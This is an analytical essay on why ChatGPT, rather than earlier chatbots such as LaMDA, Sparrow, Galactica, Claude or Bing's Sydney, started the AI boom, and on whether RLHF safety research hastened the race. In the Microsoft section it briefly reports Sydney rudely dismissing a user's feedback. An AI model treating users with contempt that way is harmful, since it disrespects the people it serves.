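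Taylor's own team also came to favour reinforcement learning. He told Lambert that after ChatGPT came out, many senior people at Meta thought the method was a dead end, but the Galactica researchers who moved to the Llama project were "quite scarred by hallucinations" and wanted models to "know what they don't know". They evidently believed that reinforcement learning could fix some of what had gone wrong with Galactica.

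But RLHF would not have resolved Black's main objection. ChatGPT had that training and still produced convincing scientific errors, and it had no better way to look up a reference than Galactica did. Feedback training would probably have made Galactica's launch less embarrassing without making the model a reliable source of science. Whether that would have kept the demo online depends partly on reasons Taylor hasn't disclosed.

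Meta's reputation made the criticism worse. Greene's article mentioned Facebook's part in election misinformation and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused data from millions of Facebook users. Ng thought a lesser-known or more trusted company would have had more leeway. He gave the example of Stability AI, which had released the image generator Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and, in his view, little criticism. The comparison is imperfect because people do not usually expect an invented picture to be accurate. Most of the scientists' objections would have applied to a model from any company.

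Meta had kept BlenderBot 3 online through similar headlines three months earlier, so distrust of the company can't by itself explain why it withdrew Galactica. Galactica may have been easier to give up because it was a small team's project that Meta had not prioritised, and because its critics were the scientists it was supposed to help. OpenAI's whole business was language models, and within days of releasing ChatGPT it had a million users to weigh against its critics.

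### What the backlash changed

The backlash also ended work that might have produced a better version. Scialom told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that the team had gone on to build Galactica Instruct, Meta's first project to collect human judgements for RLHF. Inside Overleaf, a scientist could ask it to swap two columns in a table, or to find a paper on a subject and add the reference automatically. Scialom says it worked very well, but he was describing his own project, and the public never got to test it because the reaction to the original led Meta not to release it.

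Meta was more careful with its next model, the first Llama, which it released in February 2023 only to researchers who filled in a form. LeCun explained that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face", according to VentureBeat. Someone leaked Llama online within about a week.

Meta's caution did not last long after ChatGPT came out. Scialom recalled that the release turned the big technology companies upside down, and that Meta's leaders soon wanted their own ChatGPT as quickly as possible. The Galactica and Llama researchers then had the company's full support for the work that became Llama 2, which Meta released for commercial use in July 2023.

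Backlash can explain why Meta withdrew the Galactica demo, but not why competitors reacted so little to LaMDA, Sparrow and BlenderBot 3. It's also unclear whether people would have kept using Galactica without the backlash. Taylor remembers that "so many people were using it", but two days of curiosity and outrage are too little evidence to tell whether they would have come back. Its focus on science would also have limited its audience. Competitors did not need the demo to study Galactica, because Meta had published the model itself and left it available after closing the web page. No competitor is known to have changed its plans in response.

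## Who else could have set off the boom

If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would probably have set off the boom a few months later with a better model. Among other companies, Anthropic and Microsoft were closest. Anthropic had a working assistant that it was keeping private, and Microsoft was testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine.

The three explanations for why the earlier systems started no race suggest different candidates. If RLHF was the missing piece, the most likely candidate was another laboratory that used it, either DeepMind or Anthropic. If caution was the obstacle, it was a company with little to lose, such as Character.AI or Inflection, two start-ups whose founders included former Google employees. If backlash was the obstacle, it was a company that the public did not resent, or one that could withstand a week of bad press.

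| Company | What it had in November 2022 | RLHF? | Open to the public? | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | LaMDA, and PaLM, a stronger base model | Not for LaMDA | Small groups, for set exercises | Bard, March 2023 |
| DeepMind | Sparrow | Yes | No | Merger with Google Brain, April 2023 |
| Meta | BlenderBot 3 and Galactica | No | Yes, though it withdrew Galactica's demo | Llama 2, July 2023 |
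| Anthropic | Claude | Yes | No | Claude's release, March 2023 |
| Microsoft | An early Bing chatbot, and access to OpenAI's next model | Unknown | Apparently, in India and Indonesia | New Bing, February 2023 |
| Inflection | A team and funding | No chatbot yet | No | Pi, its first chatbot, May 2023 |
| Character.AI | Chatbots that played characters | Unknown | Yes, from September | Phone app, May 2023 |

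### Character.AI

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had led the work on LaMDA, opened Character.AI to the public about eleven weeks before ChatGPT came out. It was free, and users could create their own characters to talk to. The founders no longer had executives to persuade or a search business to protect. If Google's caution was the only reason LaMDA didn't start a boom, Character.AI should have started one.

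Google had good reason to watch what two of its best-known former engineers were doing at their start-up, but it had not changed course by early November. This is good evidence that a free chatbot from an incautious start-up was not enough to set off the boom.

Character.AI is weaker evidence about LaMDA itself. De Freitas and Shazeer could not take Google's model with them, so they had to train their own with a start-up's resources. They also offered it as entertainment, with a notice telling users that everything the characters said was made up. The notice was sensible for role-play, but it gave users no reason to bring a cover letter or a broken program, so Character.AI had the same weakness as LaMDA and BlenderBot 3.

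Character.AI may only have needed more time to set off the boom, but its growth in 2023 doesn't show how it would have done without ChatGPT, which had already made chatbots famous. Investors valued the company at $1 billion that March, and people downloaded its phone app 1.7 million times in its first week in May.

### Anthropic's unreleased assistant

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving in late 2020. In March 2023, Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* said the company had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering it to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

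Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast in 2026 that the company had held back because it worried a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to make such systems safe, according to NDTV. He thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting, but that "the world gained a few months".

This account flatters Anthropic, which sells itself on safety and competes with OpenAI, but it isn't just hindsight. The 2023 document already explained that the company was careful about demonstrating its most capable models because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

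Claude might have started a race in 2022. Anthropic fits all three predictions better than any other company, since it had RLHF, no older business to protect and almost no public reputation to overcome. One of its models had also done well in Stanford's tests, although that model may not have been Claude.

Anthropic might have struggled to serve the public, however. By the end of January 2023, ChatGPT had reached its limit of 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave these numbers to Satya Nadella in messages described by GeekWire. (They also fit the lower estimates of ChatGPT's early use better than the famous 100 million.) OpenAI ran out of capacity even with Microsoft's data centres. Anthropic would probably have needed a waiting list much sooner, which could have slowed public excitement without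 doing much to reassure Google.

### Why OpenAI launched when it did

Claude influenced OpenAI even though Anthropic kept it private. In June 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had considered releasing a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023, but that it heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022. Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as quickly as possible. One person recalled the feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks", according to the version of the report carried by Inside Retail.

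The report relies on four unnamed people, but it is consistent with the 2023 account in which OpenAI launched to avoid being upstaged. OpenAI used the two weeks to finish a product it had already begun. John Schulman had been working on a chat interface, and another group was building a "super-assistant".

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. If OpenAI would otherwise have waited until then to release a chatbot, the rumours about Claude brought ChatGPT forward by about 15 weeks. Amodei may be right that the world gained a few months because Anthropic held back, but the world might have gained over three more months if nobody at OpenAI had heard about Claude.

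The people who built ChatGPT were unsure it was worth releasing. They debated whether to offer a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding instead, and Schulman argued for keeping it general, according to an article from The Verge reposted by Techyes (2024). Some wanted to wait for GPT-4. The team saw chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedents, and Galactica's withdrawal in November 2022 made them more worried about releasing one, rather than pushing them to compete.

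The night before the launch, the team tried ChatGPT on ten questions and found only half of its answers acceptable. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast* reports that the team was still split over whether to go ahead. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", as quoted by Willison (2025). Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on BG2Pod that the product was free because OpenAI meant it as a demo and planned to wind it down after a month. When the user numbers came in, the team thought its measurements were broken.

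Most accounts of ChatGPT's humble beginnings come from people who work or worked at OpenAI, and successful companies like telling such stories. But Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo" on the day it came out, before it had succeeded. The staff who bet on its popularity guessed far too low, and many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice the launch, according to the account quoted by Willison.

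Further evidence comes from the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that nobody had told them about ChatGPT's launch and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* reports that the jury heard Toner's account in a video deposition during the 2026 trial. Shivon Zilis, also a former board member, said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

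Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason for some caution about her evidence. But Altman did not really dispute her main point. GeekWire reports that he called ChatGPT a "research preview" using existing technology and said the board had discussed a chat product for months, but admitted that he had probably not emailed the board about this release. If he had expected it to transform the industry, he would have had a stronger reason to tell the board. However, Toner said she was used to the board not being informed, so his silence is only weak evidence of what he expected.

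The court filings also contain evidence that OpenAI may have launched ChatGPT to make money. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in notes from 2022 that the company's most-cited goal that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see this before investing as much as $10 billion more. The revenue goal explains why OpenAI was hiring salespeople, but it is a poor explanation for a free demo that the company planned to close. There is clearer evidence of pressure from Microsoft after the launch. In January 2023 Nadella told Altman that charging for ChatGPT "sooner is best", and OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February.

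### Microsoft's Bing chatbot

Microsoft had been testing simple chatbots in Bing since 2017. By 2021 it was working towards one general chatbot, code-named Sydney, according to another Verge article reposted by Techyes. OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. That August, Altman demonstrated a chatbot powered by GPT-4 at a private dinner, according to evidence from the Musk case that Techyes also reposted.

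Some members of the public had used Sydney before ChatGPT came out. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained on a Microsoft forum about a rude chatbot in Bing. It had told the user, "I do not need or want your feedback" (Willison, 2023, *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*). Ben Schmidt, who drew attention to the complaint in February 2023, concluded that Microsoft had tested Sydney in India and Indonesia before the United States (Fortune, 2023).

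Microsoft told Digital Trends that Sydney was an old name for a feature "based on earlier models", which it had been testing for more than a year. The company did not say which model had insulted the user in November, so it is not clear whether Indian users had access to GPT-4 before ChatGPT came out. Hardly anyone noticed the trial for three months.

Microsoft would probably have released a better version of its chatbot in 2023 even if ChatGPT had never existed. It had the model, the chatbot already worked, and the company had worried about Google for years. In a 2019 email, Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, wrote that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing the two companies' ability to train models. Nadella forwarded the email to explain why he wanted to invest in OpenAI.

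A chatbot from Microsoft might have alarmed Google even more than ChatGPT did, because it would have competed directly with Google's search engine. But Bing had few users, and without ChatGPT's popularity to take advantage of, Microsoft might have kept its chatbot behind a waiting list for longer. The new Bing also depended on OpenAI's model, so Microsoft's plans don't show that the boom could have happened without OpenAI.

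### Could a big company have gone first?

Ross Taylor, who led the Galactica project, told Lambert that the revolution in language models "was never going to start at a big tech company". In his view, a language model trades some accuracy for creativity, and people who compare it with a search engine notice the lost accuracy first. They are less forgiving when they already distrust the company, and many people distrusted Meta.

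Shazeer's argument is more about incentives. Since leaving Google, he has said that large companies have too much brand risk to launch anything fun. A successful entertaining chatbot adds little to Google's revenue at first, but one that praises Hitler can damage the whole company. A start-up has much to gain and hardly any reputation to lose.

Both arguments suit the people making them. Taylor's makes Galactica's failure look inevitable, and Shazeer had a start-up to promote. Taylor also undercuts his claim in the same interview by saying that Galactica would sometimes have succeeded if history could be run several times. If so, a big company could have gone first, and Meta was partly unlucky.

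A big company could release a badly behaved chatbot and keep it online, as Microsoft did, but Microsoft did so after ChatGPT had taken the first round of criticism. Soon after ChatGPT came out, TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* predicted that ChatGPT would draw complaints that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and that people would learn from its mistakes to be sceptical of chatbots, making it safer for Google to follow. The risk to reputation therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle to releasing the first chatbot than to releasing a later one.

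The same article quotes a prediction from Blake Lemoine, the former Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient. He said that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA, which would smoke ChatGPT". Google announced the release within ten weeks, but LaMDA did not outperform ChatGPT. Lemoine's prediction is better evidence than Sundar Pichai's later claim that Google was close to launching a chatbot anyway, because Lemoine made it before anyone knew what Google would do. It suggests that people who knew the company expected it to wait for a threat.

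DeepMind had RLHF, but its planned private beta of Sparrow would have reached only a limited group of people, so it probably would not have started a race by itself. Meta was further behind because it had not yet trained a chatbot with RLHF.

Inflection had even less to lose than Character.AI, but it had nothing to release. Mustafa Suleyman left Google in January 2022 and announced the company with his co-founders that March, so ITPro must be wrong that he was still at Google when ChatGPT came out. The word "launch" causes some confusion because it can mean either the company's announcement or the release of its chatbot, Pi, more than a year later. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic had all released chatbots.

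### Did safety research hasten the race?

The answer matters for an argument among people who worry about dangerous AI, because some of them developed RLHF. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, thought training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour was the simplest plausible way to make it do what they want. He expected the method to struggle with very capable systems, because people would find their actions hard to evaluate, but he believed researchers needed a working version before they could study its failures and build something better.

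Christiano's main critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argues that if RLHF made ChatGPT a success, and ChatGPT made Google and Microsoft rush, then safety researchers helped cause the kind of race they feared. This commenter estimates that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and credits RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

To defend the $10 billion, the critic guesses that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion and could vary by about 50% depending on the year. Perhaps half of that variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, would come from how well AI products did. To add $10 billion, ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of the product-related variation, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

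Christiano at first called the figure unreasonable but accepted it once he understood how broadly the critic defined AI investment. An extra $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Another commenter thought the totals were far too high, because companies could not hire people fast enough to spend so much. If so, the critic's method would produce a smaller sum, although any given sum would matter more.

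The two still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive:

| | Christiano | His critic |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Importance of RLHF to ChatGPT's success | Modest | At least half of the impact |
| Would others have adopted RLHF? | Yes, when it became commercially important | Doubtful without the safety researchers |

The critic estimates that RLHF accounts for at least 4 to 8 weeks, but only if nobody else would have developed it in time. The critic later raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% after reading the doubtful figure of 100 million monthly users. All of these numbers are guesses, and the two people disagree less than the tone of their argument suggests.

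The earlier chatbots provide some evidence on whether others would have adopted RLHF. DeepMind used RLHF to train Sparrow and published the results two months before ChatGPT came out. The critic was therefore wrong to claim that only OpenAI and Anthropic had their own systems for RLHF, and to treat Anthropic as a special case because many of the same people had worked at both.

But Sparrow was not an independent invention either, because Geoffrey Irving, one of its researchers, had started OpenAI's team for training language models on human feedback before he moved to DeepMind. Amodei had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI and had persuaded him to use feedback from real people in the first project instead of starting with a simulation. The three laboratories known to have used RLHF for chatbots in 2022 all had people from the same small circle, most of whom were interested in safety. Sparrow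 is therefore some evidence for Christiano's claim that the race did not depend on OpenAI's own RLHF team, but it does not show that the method would have spread without safety researchers.

LaMDA and BlenderBot 3 support the critic on this point. Google and Meta had plenty of money and commercial motives, but their chatbot teams had still not adopted RLHF when those systems came out. The two systems also support Christiano's argument that RLHF mattered less than it seemed to. Their base models were weaker than ChatGPT's, so RLHF would probably not have turned either one into ChatGPT.

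Galactica supports the critic's case better, because its worst answers did most of the damage to its launch, and RLHF may be best at preventing such answers. But Taylor's team was already planning to use RLHF, and wanted it to improve the product, not to reduce catastrophic risk. This suggests that commercial developers were starting to see the value of the method, though they could learn from OpenAI's published work on InstructGPT.

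Christiano and the critic also disagree about Schulman's motives. Christiano believes Schulman would have built something as good as ChatGPT anyway, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded. The critic replies that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stopped if someone had convinced him that RLHF was speeding up commercial AI. Christiano doubts this because he thinks Schulman wanted to make useful things.

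Christiano also complained that if people gave every contributor as much credit as the critic gave RLHF, the credit would add up to far more than the total investment. OpenAI's existence, good chips, Google's hesitation and GPT-3 could each get a large share. A commenter pointed out that such a sum isn't necessarily a mistake. If two founders start a company and neither would have done it alone, the whole company depends on each of them, so their separate contributions add up to 200%. RLHF and a free chat page could likewise both have been needed to start a boom.

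Christiano argued in 2023 that language models were already much better than most people realised, and that the public would have found out by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before. Evidence from 2026 supports the second claim, since OpenAI had considered launching its assistant with GPT-4, according to Reuters. The November launch therefore probably brought the boom forward by months at most. We can infer little about RLHF itself from this, because OpenAI would almost certainly have used it for the later assistant too.

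A 15-week delay in the boom would also have delayed powerful AI by less than 15 weeks, since OpenAI and others were developing better models anyway. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it. Over four years, 0.3% is about four days, consistent with his estimate that he brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". He called these wild guesses, and they cover only his own contribution, so the effect of everyone who worked on RLHF could be several times larger.

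Christiano thought that delaying RLHF would also have had drawbacks, because people would have gone on underestimating language models and the eventual rush could have been more sudden. One commenter answered that it would be better for everyone to find out how capable the models are and then decide not to rush. Anthropic defends RLHF as the foundation for later safety methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles.

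Anthropic's history suggests that RLHF did not make a race unavoidable. For months, the company had an assistant trained with RLHF and chose not to release it. Christiano also distinguished the research from the launch. He thought it was reasonable to call the release of ChatGPT "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", but denied that his research deserved much of the blame.
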